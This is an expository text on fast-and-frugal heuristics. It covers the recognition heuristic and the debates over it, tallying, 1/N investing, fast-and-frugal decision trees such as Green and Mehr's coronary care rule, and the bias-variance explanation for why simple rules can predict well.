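Newspapers write more about large cities than about small ones, and people are more likely to have heard of the cities that newspapers write about. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measured both relationships for the 83 German cities in their earlier competition. They counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each city between 1985 and 1997, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They did the same for large American cities with the German weekly *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

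| Correlation between | German cities | American cities |
|---|---|---|
| Population and newspaper mentions | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and recognition | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Whether people recognize a city depends more closely on its media coverage than on its population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose are large cities that get little coverage abroad, so fewer people in other countries have heard of them than their size would suggest.

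A person's recognition validity, α, is the share of correct inferences that recognition gives among the pairs in which that person recognises exactly one option. The validity of other cues is also a share of correct inferences. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 20 Berlin residents about ten topics and found average recognition validities from 0.64 for the largest seas to 0.95 for the largest Indian cities.

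### How accurate the rule is

Suppose that someone recognises n out of N options and answers a question about every possible pair. There are three kinds of pair:

- In n(N − n) pairs they recognise one option, follow the heuristic and are right with probability α.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs they recognise neither option, guess, and are right half the time.
- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs they recognise both options and use whatever else they know. The probability that they are right is the knowledge validity, β.

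There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs altogether, so the expected share of correct answers is

f(n) = [α · n(N − n) + ½ · (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β · n(n − 1)/2] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2].

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them, the middle sister has heard of 50, and the eldest has heard of all 100. Recognition validity is 0.8 and knowledge validity is 0.6.

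The middle sister recognises only one city in 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs and gets 2,000 of these right. She recognises neither city in 1,225 pairs, where she can expect 612.5 correct guesses, and both in the remaining 1,225, where she gets 735 right. Her expected total is 3,347.5 out of 4,950, or 67.6%. The eldest sister can never use the heuristic and scores 60%.

| Sister | Cities recognised | Correct if α = 0.8 | Correct if α = 0.55 |
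|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 50 | 67.6% | 55% |
| Eldest | 100 | 60% | 60% |

In the last column, where fame is a poor guide to size, the middle sister gets only 1,375 of the 2,500 mixed pairs right and falls five percentage points behind the eldest. The two sisters tie when recognition validity is about 0.65.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer call it a less-is-more effect when someone who recognises fewer options scores higher than someone who recognises them all. The formula gives this effect whenever α is greater than β. Suppose a person has heard of 99 of the 100 cities and then hears of the last one. Only the 99 pairs containing that city are affected. The person used to answer them by recognition, with accuracy α, and now has to use other knowledge, with accuracy β, so their score falls if α is greater.

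The effect can be very small. With α at 0.8, the best score is 68.1%, for someone who recognises 60 cities. With α at 0.61, the best score comes from recognising 91 cities and is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than the score from recognising all 100.

This assumes that α and β stay the same as n changes. Among the Chicago students, recognition validity (α) was about 80% however many German cities a student knew. But a single person's validity shifts with each new name they learn, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer also ran a simulation without the assumption. Their program learned the 83 cities in order of fame, starting with Munich, and was tested after each one. When it also learned which cities had been exposition sites and which had top-league football teams, it scored lower with all 83 cities than with only 23. With all nine cues the curve was nearly flat, although 24 points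 on it were still higher than the score for complete knowledge, so someone who knows that much about the cities gains little from not recognizing some of them.

### Cities, football and Wimbledon

Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students every pair drawn from the 25 or 30 largest German cities. When a student recognised only one of the two, they chose it 90% of the time on average, and every student did so at least 73% of the time.

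In another experiment, 52 Chicago students answered questions about the 22 largest cities in the United States and the 22 largest in Germany. They scored 71.1% on American cities and 71.4% on German ones. The near tie is surprising because the students knew far more about their own country. Someone who knew only the three largest American cities in order, and guessed on the rest, would score 63% on average.

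People have also used recognition to predict sports results. In a 1997 study by Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal, 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football forecast 32 FA Cup matches and got 63% right, compared with 66% for 54 British students. When only one of the two teams was completely unfamiliar to a Turkish student, the student picked the other 95% of the time.

Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings expected the rule to fail at tennis, because players can stay famous after their form declines and are best known in their own countries. They asked German amateur players which contestants in the 2004 Wimbledon men's singles they had heard of, and ranked the contestants by the number of amateurs who recognised them. The amateurs recognised about half of the contestants on average. According to Goldstein's review, choosing the better-known player correctly predicted the winner in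 72% of the 127 matches. The two official world rankings were right in 66% and 68% of matches, and the tournament's seedings in 69%.

Recognition beat the seedings by only about four matches, too few to show that it is better. But Benjamin Scheibehenne and Arndt Bröder got basically the same result at Wimbledon in 2005, so the close match with the seedings is probably not luck. These forecasts pooled many people's recognition, which gives a finer ranking of players than one person's yes-or-no answers.

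### When people know something that contradicts recognition

Goldstein and Gigerenzer originally claimed that once a person recognises only one option, "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition." They tested this by teaching 21 students that nine of Germany's 30 largest cities have a top-league football team and that a city with a team is larger than one without in 78% of pairs. The students also learned the names of four well-known cities with a team and four without one. They then had to choose the larger of two cities, one that they knew had no team and one they had never heard of. They chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 such pairs, or 92%, and 12 of the 21 students always did.

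The test is weaker than it looks, because a person who weighed both recognition and the football cue would also have picked the recognised city. From what the students had learned, the unknown city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. If it had one, it was larger with probability 0.78, and if not, the football cue was of no help. The unknown city was therefore larger with a probability of about 0.56. Recognition favoured the recognised city, with a validity that is typically around 0.8 for such students.

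Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, tested the heuristic with recognised cities that people knew to be small. He asked 50 people at Stanford to compare nearby towns such as Sausalito and Milpitas with invented cities such as Heingjing and Rhavadran. In the 81 cases where a person recognised only the real town, they judged it larger 37% of the time.

In a second experiment, 172 students compared invented cities with places that are famous for reasons other than size, including Chernobyl, Los Alamos and Timbuktu. They judged the famous place larger in slightly over 40% of 410 cases. Oppenheimer also checked the pairs whose names seemed to come from the same country, such as Chernobyl and Svatlanov, and found the same pattern.

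Goldstein replies that nobody can calculate a recognition validity for cities that don't exist, so we can't tell whether people should have relied on recognition. In the original studies, participants knew they were comparing the largest cities of a real country. He also says that the heuristic is for inferring an unknown quantity, and that someone who already knows a town is small has nothing to infer. He admits that the 2002 paper used "further information" and "further cue values" interchangeably, which may have misled readers.

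This answers the first experiment fairly well, but it narrows the 2002 claim. It is less convincing for the second, because the students didn't know that the cities were invented, and Oppenheimer had picked places whose size they were unlikely to know. They seem to have asked themselves why they had heard of Chernobyl. Oppenheimer argues that if people must consider such details before deciding whether to use the heuristic, they are no longer relying on a single cue, and the heuristic loses much of its speed.

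In *Recognition is used as one cue among others*, Richter and Späth taught German participants whether certain American cities they recognised had an international airport. The participants then compared these cities with ones they didn't recognise. They chose the recognised city 98% of the time if they knew it had an airport, 95% if they had no information about an airport, and 82% if they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other cues.

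Goldstein and Gigerenzer obtained the individual data and found that the participants fell into two groups, which the average did not show. Most chose the recognised city in 97 to 100% of their 32 judgements, even when they knew that it had no airport. The rest seemed to guess or to follow some other strategy. Thorsten Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski found a similar split in 2008. About half of their participants always chose the recognised city despite three cues against it.

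Both readings fit part of the data, since the airport clearly changed some people's answers and not others'. But a person who chose the recognised city every time may still have considered the airport. Someone who added up the two cues but gave recognition a larger weight would make the same choices, as with the noncompensatory weights discussed for take-the-best.

Pachur and Hertwig (2006) asked people which of two infectious diseases is more common, a question on which recognition validity was only 0.60. People often ignored recognition when they had direct knowledge of how rare a disease was. But they answered faster when they followed recognition than when they went against it, and they followed it more often under time pressure. This suggests that people first notice whether they know a name, and need extra time to decide against recognition.

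Rüdiger Pohl (2006) found that people rely on recognition more when it predicts the answer. Recognition predicts the population of Swiss cities well (α = 0.86) but not their distance from the centre of Switzerland (α = 0.51). Participants' answers agreed with recognition 89% of the time for population and 54% for distance. Goldstein counts this as evidence for the heuristic, because he and Gigerenzer expect people to use it only where it works.

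Pohl also found that people chose a recognised city more often when they knew something else about it than when they only recognised its name, and he inferred that some of them use the extra knowledge. Goldstein suggests another explanation: cities people know more about may also be larger and produce a stronger feeling of recognition. Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, reanalysed published experiments and also found more reliance on recognition when people had further knowledge. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition is all or nothing.

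Hilbig and Pohl (2008) pointed to a problem with counting how often people choose the recognised city. Someone who relies only on recognition can't know when it is misleading, so they would choose the recognised city just as often when it is the wrong answer as when it is the right one. But participants chose it in 82% of the pairs where it was right and 76% of those where it was wrong.

These two numbers give a rough estimate of how often people rely on recognition alone. Suppose they do so in a share r of the pairs, and in the rest use other knowledge that is right with probability k. They then choose the recognised city with probability r + (1 − r)k when it is larger and r + (1 − r)(1 − k) when it is smaller. These probabilities add up to 1 + r, and 0.82 + 0.76 = 1.58, so r is 0.58. On this model, people relied on recognition alone in only 58% of the pairs, although they chose the recognised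 city in about 80%. Goldstein calls the six-point difference slight and says nobody has shown what the extra knowledge is.

Researchers also dispute which experiments count as tests of the heuristic. Goldstein says that it applies only if recognition validity is substantial, people recall the cues from memory instead of reading them off a screen, and they learned the names in ordinary life. Most of the experiments with contrary results fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Hilbig objects in *Precise models deserve precise measures* (2010) that the conditions leave very little room for testing the heuristic. He adds that Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught their own participants about football teams in the laboratory.

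Goldstein's best counterargument is that the critics inferred from people's deviations from the heuristic that they must be weighing several cues, without testing a model that does so. Marewski and colleagues tested five such models in 2010, and none predicted people's judgements better than the recognition heuristic. But in the later paper *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions*, a model that combines recognition with other cues described most participants better than the heuristic did, even though they had to recall the cues from memory. Together, the experiments show that recognition strongly influences judgement and that some people follow it alone, but they don't show that most people do.

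Most of these experiments use some version of the city task. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* questions whether results from such a familiar and orderly task will carry over to novel situations.

### Advertising, news and whether people notice

A company can break the link between fame and the criterion by paying for attention. Goldstein and Gigerenzer give the example of Oliviero Toscani's advertisements for the clothing company Benetton, which showed images such as a dying AIDS patient instead of clothes. By Toscani's account, the advertisements made Benetton one of the five best-known brands in the world, ahead of Chanel. This fame came from the photographs, so it was a poor guide to the quality of the clothes.

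Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown (1990) showed that people can choose a familiar brand over a better product. Their participants tasted peanut butter from three jars, one of high quality and two of low quality, and in a blind test most preferred the good one. The researchers then randomly labelled one jar with a familiar brand and the other two with unfamiliar brands. When the good peanut butter had an unfamiliar label, only 20% of participants chose it, while 73% chose a low-quality one with the familiar label. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% preferred the one with the familiar label. The label may have changed how the peanut butter tasted to participants, rather than leading them to ignore the taste.

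People also forget where they came across a name. In experiments by Larry Jacoby and colleagues in 1989, participants read a list of names and the next day sometimes judged the obscure ones to be famous. Goldstein and Gigerenzer produced a similar confusion in 16 residents of Munich, who answered questions about American cities once a week for four weeks. In the first week, participants judged an unknown city larger than a known one 9.6% of the time. By the fourth week, they chose the formerly unknown cities 17.2% of the time, and their accuracy on a set of repeated questions had fallen from 74.8% to 71.3%. With so few participants, the drop in accuracy is only weak evidence. The effect on choices was clearer. When they knew one city's name only from the laboratory and the other name was completely new, they judged the first city larger 74% of the time.

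Goldstein's condition that people must have learned the names in ordinary life rules out names made familiar in a laboratory. It doesn't rule out names made familiar by advertising or by a disaster that puts a small town in the news for weeks.

The formula shows roughly how much news of this kind can matter. Suppose the middle sister has heard of 50 cities, none among the ten smallest, and bad news then makes some of the smallest cities famous. She still follows the heuristic, and her knowledge validity stays at 0.6.

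| Small cities that become famous | Recognition validity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 67.6% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 63.4% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 59.6% |

One exception lowers her score by less than a point, and ten out of 100 eliminate her advantage over the eldest sister. The errors are concentrated in certain comparisons. Once she has heard of the smallest city, she is wrong every time she compares it with one she hasn't heard of. Before, she guessed in those comparisons and was right half the time.

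People do seem to notice when recognition is useless for a whole type of question, as with distances in Switzerland, but it is doubtful that they would notice smaller differences in its usefulness. Across 43 experimental conditions, Goldstein reports a correlation of 0.57 between recognition validity and the share of choices that agreed with recognition. But in the studies by Pohl and by Pachur and Hertwig, people for whom recognition was a worse guide did not rely on it less than others doing the same task. Goldstein suggests that the participants in Pachur and Hertwig's study may have differed too little for a link to show, since most had validities between 0.55 and 0.65. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* tested the same people on two topics. They relied on recognition more for the topic where it was generally more useful, but, as in the other two studies, the change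 was unrelated to how useful it was for them personally.

People are also poor at noticing that someone has selected the questions. Pohl chose a set of mountains for which recognition was hardly better than chance, and his participants mostly relied on recognition anyway. Goldstein thinks that people assume a sample is fair unless something makes them suspicious. But suspicion doesn't always help. When he and Gigerenzer asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee wrongly chose it because they expected a trick question.

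## Tallying, equal shares and short decision trees

A person using take-the-best has to know which cue is best but can ignore most of the others. A person who tallies looks at every cue and chooses the option that more cues favour, guessing if there is a tie. They need to know which way each cue points, but not how good it is.

### Tallying

Psychologists noticed how well equal weighting works while comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting the rate at which they argue from the rate at which they have sex. In data on 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did.

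Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared equal weights with regression in 1974. For equal weights, they put all the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and added them up. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for expert or student judges, for equal weights, and for regression tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Regression | Cases per cue |
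|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 78 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 37 |

Dawes lists the grades twice because two groups of judges predicted them. Counted that way, equal weights predicted better than regression in three of the four comparisons, but on only two of the three sets of people. Regression predicted better on the set with by far the most cases. Dawes estimates that regression weights tend to do worse than equal weights on new cases when there are fewer than 15 to 20 cases per cue. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers estimated the weights for the faculty ratings from half the students, about 18 per cue, and equal weights still predicted much better.

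Gigerenzer and Brighton note that the comparison was slightly unfair because only regression had to predict cases it had not been fitted to. This can't have mattered much, because tallying weights all cues equally and has almost nothing left to fit once the cue directions are set. In the 20 data sets described earlier, where both methods had to predict new cases, tallying was one percentage point more accurate.

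Equal weights come close to the best ones because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking of the options. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated cues X and Y on the same scale, for which the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Totals correlate even more strongly when the cues are positively correlated. If the best weights for three uncorrelated cues are 10, 1 and 1, an equally weighted total correlates with the best-weighted total at only 0.69. If each pair of cues correlates at 0.5, the two totals correlate at 0.88.

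In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out when equal weights do best. Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise their conditions: the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the criterion, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues correlate with one another.

The most extensive test is *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), in which Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects. They let each method learn from one pair of objects at a time and never used an object twice. In their version of tallying, each cue votes for the option with the higher value, or the lower if the cue points that way, however small the difference. Tallying was generally the most accurate method early in learning. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had found take-the-best ahead from three objects up, but they did not test tallying with the original numerical cue values.

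The order changed when the methods could learn from half the objects in each data set.

| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees grown by a standard algorithm (CART) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| The single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Tallying came last by a small margin. Even the single best cue beat it, so in many of these data sets one cue held most of the useful information and adding the others made predictions worse.

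#### A cue that points the wrong way

Someone who tallies has to learn the direction of every cue, which takes few examples when the cue is good. Suppose a cue favours the right option in 80% of the pairs it separates. By Şimşek and Buckmann's formula, a person who has seen one such pair has an 80% chance of getting the direction right, and after five pairs the chance is 94%. If the cue is right only 55% of the time, the person still has a 41% chance of getting the direction wrong after five pairs.

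Reversing a good cue makes tallying much less accurate. Suppose three cues always separate the options and are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then right in 90% of pairs. If the person has one cue backwards, that cue is right only 20% of the time and the majority's accuracy drops to 70%, which is worse than using one good cue alone. The drop is smaller with more cues, and with five, reversing one lowers accuracy from 94% to 85%. Weak cues are easier to get backwards, but reversing one does less harm. If the three cues are each right 60% of the time, reversing one lowers accuracy by about ten points (from 65% to 55%) instead of nineteen.

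#### A cue that deserves most of the weight

Tallying also fails in the environments that suit take-the-best. Suppose the first cue has a validity of 0.95 and two others have 0.6, and the cues are again independent and always separate the options. Following the first cue alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, while tallying gives it 82% of the time. In 17% of pairs, both weak cues favor the option the first cue rejects, so tallying follows them, although the first cue is right in about nine in ten of those pairs.

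Dawes reports a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly on average, and linear models about 78%. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Dawes picked that ratio after the fact, so its two-point lead over the models means little. The result is still a good reason to check whether one cue dominates before weighting all the cues equally.

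### Splitting money equally

The 1/N rule applies equal weights to investments. An investor puts 1/N of the money into each of the N available funds or other assets and periodically trades back to equal shares.

The standard alternative to equal shares is the mean-variance method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The investor estimates every asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then computes the shares that give the best balance of return and risk. For 50 assets, the investor must estimate 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. When an interviewer asked Markowitz how he had invested for his own retirement, he said he "went 50-50".

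DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns, mostly American shares. None of the 14 was consistently better. The 2006 draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N*, sets out the details. Each month the researchers estimated what a model needed from the previous 120 months, invested accordingly, and recorded the next month's return. They scored the results in three ways:

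- On the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), 1/N ranked behind three models. All three aim for the lowest risk and don't estimate average returns at all, and one of them is a blend with 1/N.
- On the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, 1/N ranked first.
- On turnover, the amount of trading needed, 1/N ranked second to simply holding the whole market.

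These rankings ignore the size of the differences, many of which are too small to be statistically significant.

For the sectors of the S&P 500 index, Markowitz's original method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted to the whole record in hindsight, but only 0.08 on months outside the data used to fit it. The ratio for 1/N was 0.19. Markowitz's method does so badly because small errors in the estimates produce extreme portfolios. DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two identical assets, each returning 8% a year with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of their money into it and bets 535% against the other.

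How long a record would the investor need? If they know how the returns vary together and have to estimate only the averages, the mean-variance method is expected to win when the number of months M satisfies

M > N / (S² − E²),

where S is the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of equal shares. With 25 assets, S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, this gives 208 months, or about 17 years. The American stock market as a whole is closer to S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, and then it takes 3,086 months, or 257 years. For 50 assets the figure doubles to over 500 years. Estimating the covariances too makes the wait somewhat longer.

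In *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) reply that the problem is poor estimates, not optimisation itself. Jason Collins relays their best example in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In February 2009 the S&P 500's average return over the previous 60 months was −5.66%, while bonds had returned about 3%. Using those figures as forecasts means assuming that shares will lose money indefinitely, which no investor would believe. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones when they estimated returns from longer records, or even when they made up plausible values.

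This criticism of the test is fair, and later data partly support it. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, reran the comparison on data up to 2023. Markowitz's method had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in none of six data sets when it used a 60-month record, in one when it used 120 months, and in three when it used all past data. For ten American industries, its Sharpe ratio was 0.06 with the 120-month record and 0.39 with all past data, against 0.22 for equal shares.

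Gelmini and Uberti compared all the original models with 1/N on the Sharpe ratio, using the 120-month record. The models significantly beat 1/N in 19 of 72 comparisons, whereas the original study had found five such results. Chance would produce about seven at the 10% level Gelmini and Uberti accept. They suspect that the turbulent markets since 2008 helped the optimising models, but no model beat 1/N in every comparison.

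Optimising does best with a long record, few assets and a best portfolio that is far better than the equal one. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, calculate that even modest forecasting ability is enough to make optimising worthwhile. Equal shares do best with many assets, short records and returns that mostly move together. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* proves that 1/N becomes optimal as N grows if a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out. Published results favouring either side deserve some suspicion. Collins cites work by Hsu and colleagues (2018), who found that most of the optimisers' advantage disappears after correcting for researchers trying many methods and reporting the successful ones.

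An investor using 1/N is most likely to go wrong in choosing N. Collins gives the example of a menu of two bonds and three shares. Splitting the money equally among the five assets puts 60% in shares, while splitting it equally between the two asset types puts 50% in shares. If a pension provider offers nine share funds and one bond fund, savers who split their money equally among the funds will hold 90% shares, whatever their age.

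### Fast-and-frugal trees

Unlike tallying and 1/N, a fast-and-frugal tree requires deciding what matters most. It sorts cases into two groups by asking yes/no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question ends the process. A tree with three questions therefore has four exits, where a full tree would have eight.

The best-known example comes from Lee Green and David Mehr, two family doctors who studied a Michigan hospital in the 1990s. Its doctors were overcrowding the coronary care unit by sending it about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks. They disliked an existing statistical aid that required them to look up probabilities on a chart and enter them into a calculator. In 1997, Green and Mehr published a decision tree with three steps.

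1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that often shifts during a heart attack? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, send the patient to an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, send them to coronary care, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

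On the hospital's own patients, the tree caught more heart attacks than the doctors did, with fewer false alarms, and it also outperformed the statistical aid. This is good evidence that three questions can be enough, but the sample was small and came from one hospital, so the exact margin is uncertain.

#### The order of exits

The designer of a tree decides which answer to each question ends the process, and this sets the balance between misses and false alarms. In an invented example, an ST change appears in 80% of patients with a heart attack and 20% of those without, chest pain is the main complaint in 90% and 60%, and another sign is present in 80% and 40%. The signs are independent within each group. If the order of the questions is fixed, four trees are possible. The table shows how each would classify 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are having a heart attack.

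| Exit after question 1 | Exit after question 2 | Heart attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: coronary care | Yes: coronary care | 0.4 | 727 |
| Yes: coronary care | No: ordinary bed | 6 | 353 |
| No: ordinary bed | Yes: coronary care | 22 | 137 |
| No: ordinary bed | No: ordinary bed | 42 | 43 |

Green and Mehr's tree is in the second row. All four trees use the same information, but they differ a hundredfold in how many heart attacks they miss. Which is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the second tree is best.

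The best choice of tree also depends on the base rate, the share of patients who are having a heart attack. If the hospital started to see many more people with mild symptoms, so that only 20 in 1,000 were having a heart attack, Green and Mehr's tree would miss about one patient and raise 384 false alarms. About 5% of the patients it sent to coronary care would be having a heart attack, compared with 21% before. If a miss still counted as 50 false alarms, the third tree would now be better, because it would miss about four patients but raise only 149 false alarms. A tree sends patients with the same three answers to the same bed at either base rate, so someone has to notice the change and redesign the exits.

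The rule can also fail for one group of patients while working for the rest. Older people and people with diabetes more often have heart attacks without chest pain. If their ST segment is normal, they go to an ordinary bed after the second question, and nobody asks the third. The tree misses 5.6% of all heart attacks in the invented example, but it would miss 12% in a group where only half of those with a heart attack complain mainly of chest pain.

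### The nine-month rule for customers

A tree can have just one question. Managers at many firms treat a customer who hasn't bought anything for a certain time as lost, and stop sending catalogues or offers. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested this rule, using cutoffs chosen by the firms' managers, against the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates from purchase records how often each customer buys and how likely they are to have left for good.

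| Firm | Cutoff | Rule correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | 9 months | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 9 months | 77% | 74% |
| Online CD shop | 6 months | 77% | 77% |

The comparison uses real customers and managers' real cutoffs, which makes it a better field test than most in this literature. But the share of correct answers can make a crude rule look better than it is. If most customers have left, predicting that all of them have left will also score well. Wübben and Wangenheim found that the model did better on one task, predicting the total number of future purchases across all customers. In 2018 Florian Artinger and colleagues, including Wangenheim and Gigerenzer, repeated the test on many more firms, added modern machine-learning methods to the comparison, and reported that the rule still performed well on average.

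The nine-month rule works when most customers buy at roughly similar intervals, but it goes wrong for those who don't. Someone who buys presents from the clothing retailer every December counts as lost each September, while someone who used to buy every week and stopped three months ago counts as active for another six. The model can tell these two apart because it compares the time since the last purchase with each customer's own habits. The rule does even worse when a shock interrupts everybody's buying. An airline that applied it at the end of 2020 would have counted a large share of its customers as lost because of the pandemic.

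Mistakes of this sort are hard to discover. If the retailer stops writing to the December customer, she may well shop elsewhere, and her record will then seem to confirm the rule. Dawes describes a similar case, in which a waiter expects a poor tip from certain guests, neglects them, and then receives a poor tip.

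## Why ignoring information can improve prediction

In several of the comparisons so far, a method that used less information predicted new cases better than one that used more. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a formula from statistics, which splits a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

Bias and variance describe the predictions a method would make from many samples of the same size, all drawn from the same environment. Bias is the difference between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is chance variation in the outcome, which no method can predict.

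Suppose the true average temperature on a certain date is 12 degrees. One method's predictions average 12 degrees across samples, with a standard deviation of 3. Another method's predictions average 11, with a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. This is 0 + 9 = 9 for the unbiased method and 1 + 1 = 2 for the biased one. A forecaster has only one sample and so makes only one prediction, which makes the biased method the better choice.

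### Fitting a curve to thirty temperatures

A polynomial of degree 4 predicted London's real temperatures best, but the error can't be split into its parts because nobody knows the true curve behind those temperatures. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a polynomial of degree 3. They drew samples of 30 noisy observations and fitted polynomials of different degrees to them.

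Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they can't bend the way a cubic does. Those of degree 3 and above were unbiased. Degree 3 predicted best. Above that, the error grew with every degree, entirely because of variance. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although only the latter can reproduce the true curve.

A standard result about least-squares fitting shows how this happens. If a polynomial with p coefficients is fitted to n observations with noise variance σ², its fitted values have an average variance of σ²p/n over the observed points. A polynomial of degree 2 has three coefficients, and one of degree 10 has eleven. In the table, b² is the squared bias of the degree-2 curve, and n is 30.

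| Degree | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error on the 30 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b² | 0.10σ² | 0.90σ² + b² |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13σ² | 0.87σ² |
| 10 | 0 | 0.37σ² | 0.63σ² |

The true curve would have an average squared error of σ² on the observations, since it misses each one by exactly the noise. The degree-10 curve has a much smaller error because it fits the noise, so it lies further from the true curve than the cubic does.

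The degree-2 curve predicts better than the degree-10 curve as long as b² is less than 0.27σ². With 300 observations instead of 30, the limit falls to 0.027σ², because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias. If the noise variance doubles, the limit doubles. Leaving out a real feature of the world can therefore improve prediction when observations are few or noisy, the two conditions that Gigerenzer and Brighton name as favouring simple heuristics.

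### Reordering the cues

The bias-variance formula holds exactly for squared errors when predicting a number, and researchers use adapted versions for right-or-wrong answers, such as which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best can't have lower bias than more flexible methods, because nearly all of them can reproduce any pattern of answers that it can. If it predicts better than they do, it must have lower variance.

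Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by comparing take-the-best with a variant that differs only in how it orders the cues. Take-the-best calculates each cue's validity from all the pairs that the cue separates. The variant does this only for the first cue. It then removes the pairs that this cue has settled, recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, picks the best, and repeats. The variant takes account of dependencies between cues. If the university cue is right mostly on pairs that the football cue has already settled, it drops down the order.

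Schmitt and Martignon proved in 2006 that the variant of take-the-best that accounts for dependencies between cues fits known cases better. On new pairs of German cities, it did worse than plain take-the-best and about as badly as several much more complex methods. The city cues do depend on each other, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.54. But a person has to estimate these dependencies from the sample, and the errors in those estimates reduce accuracy more than using the dependencies improves it. Naive Bayes also benefits from ignoring dependencies, and often predicts better than more sophisticated methods even though it treats dependent cues as independent.

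To find out when the plain rule wins, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments without noise. In the binary environment, an object's cue values are the digits of its criterion value in base 2. With three cues, the weights are therefore 4, 2 and 1, and an object with the values 1, 0, 1 has a criterion value of 5. These weights are noncompensatory, and the cues are uncorrelated. In the Guttman environment, each object has all the positive cue values of the object below it, plus one more. With five cues, the objects from lowest to highest are 00001, 00011, 00111, 01111 and 11111, so any cue that differs between two objects points to the higher one.

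Plain take-the-best predicted better than the other rule in the Guttman environment and worse in the binary one. Both rules were unbiased in both environments, and nearly all of the difference came from variance.

The definitions suggest that this happens because the variant makes the better cue easier to recognise. In the binary environment with three cues, the validities are 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and the last two are close enough that a small sample can put them in the wrong order. Once the first cue has settled its pairs, the second cue is right on every remaining pair that it separates, in any sample, while the third is right on three quarters of those it separates.

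The ladder has the opposite effect. Suppose someone has seen only 00011, 00111 and 11111 and now has to compare 00111 with 01111, which differ only on the second cue. With plain take-the-best, they follow this cue because it was right on both pairs it separated. With the variant, if they started with the first cue, they have already discarded those two pairs. The second cue doesn't separate the remaining pair, so they have no record of its accuracy and may have to guess.

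The guarantee of noncompensatory weights therefore holds only for someone who already knows the cue order. Someone who has to learn the order from a few cases may do better with a more complicated method.

### The dispute over learning curves

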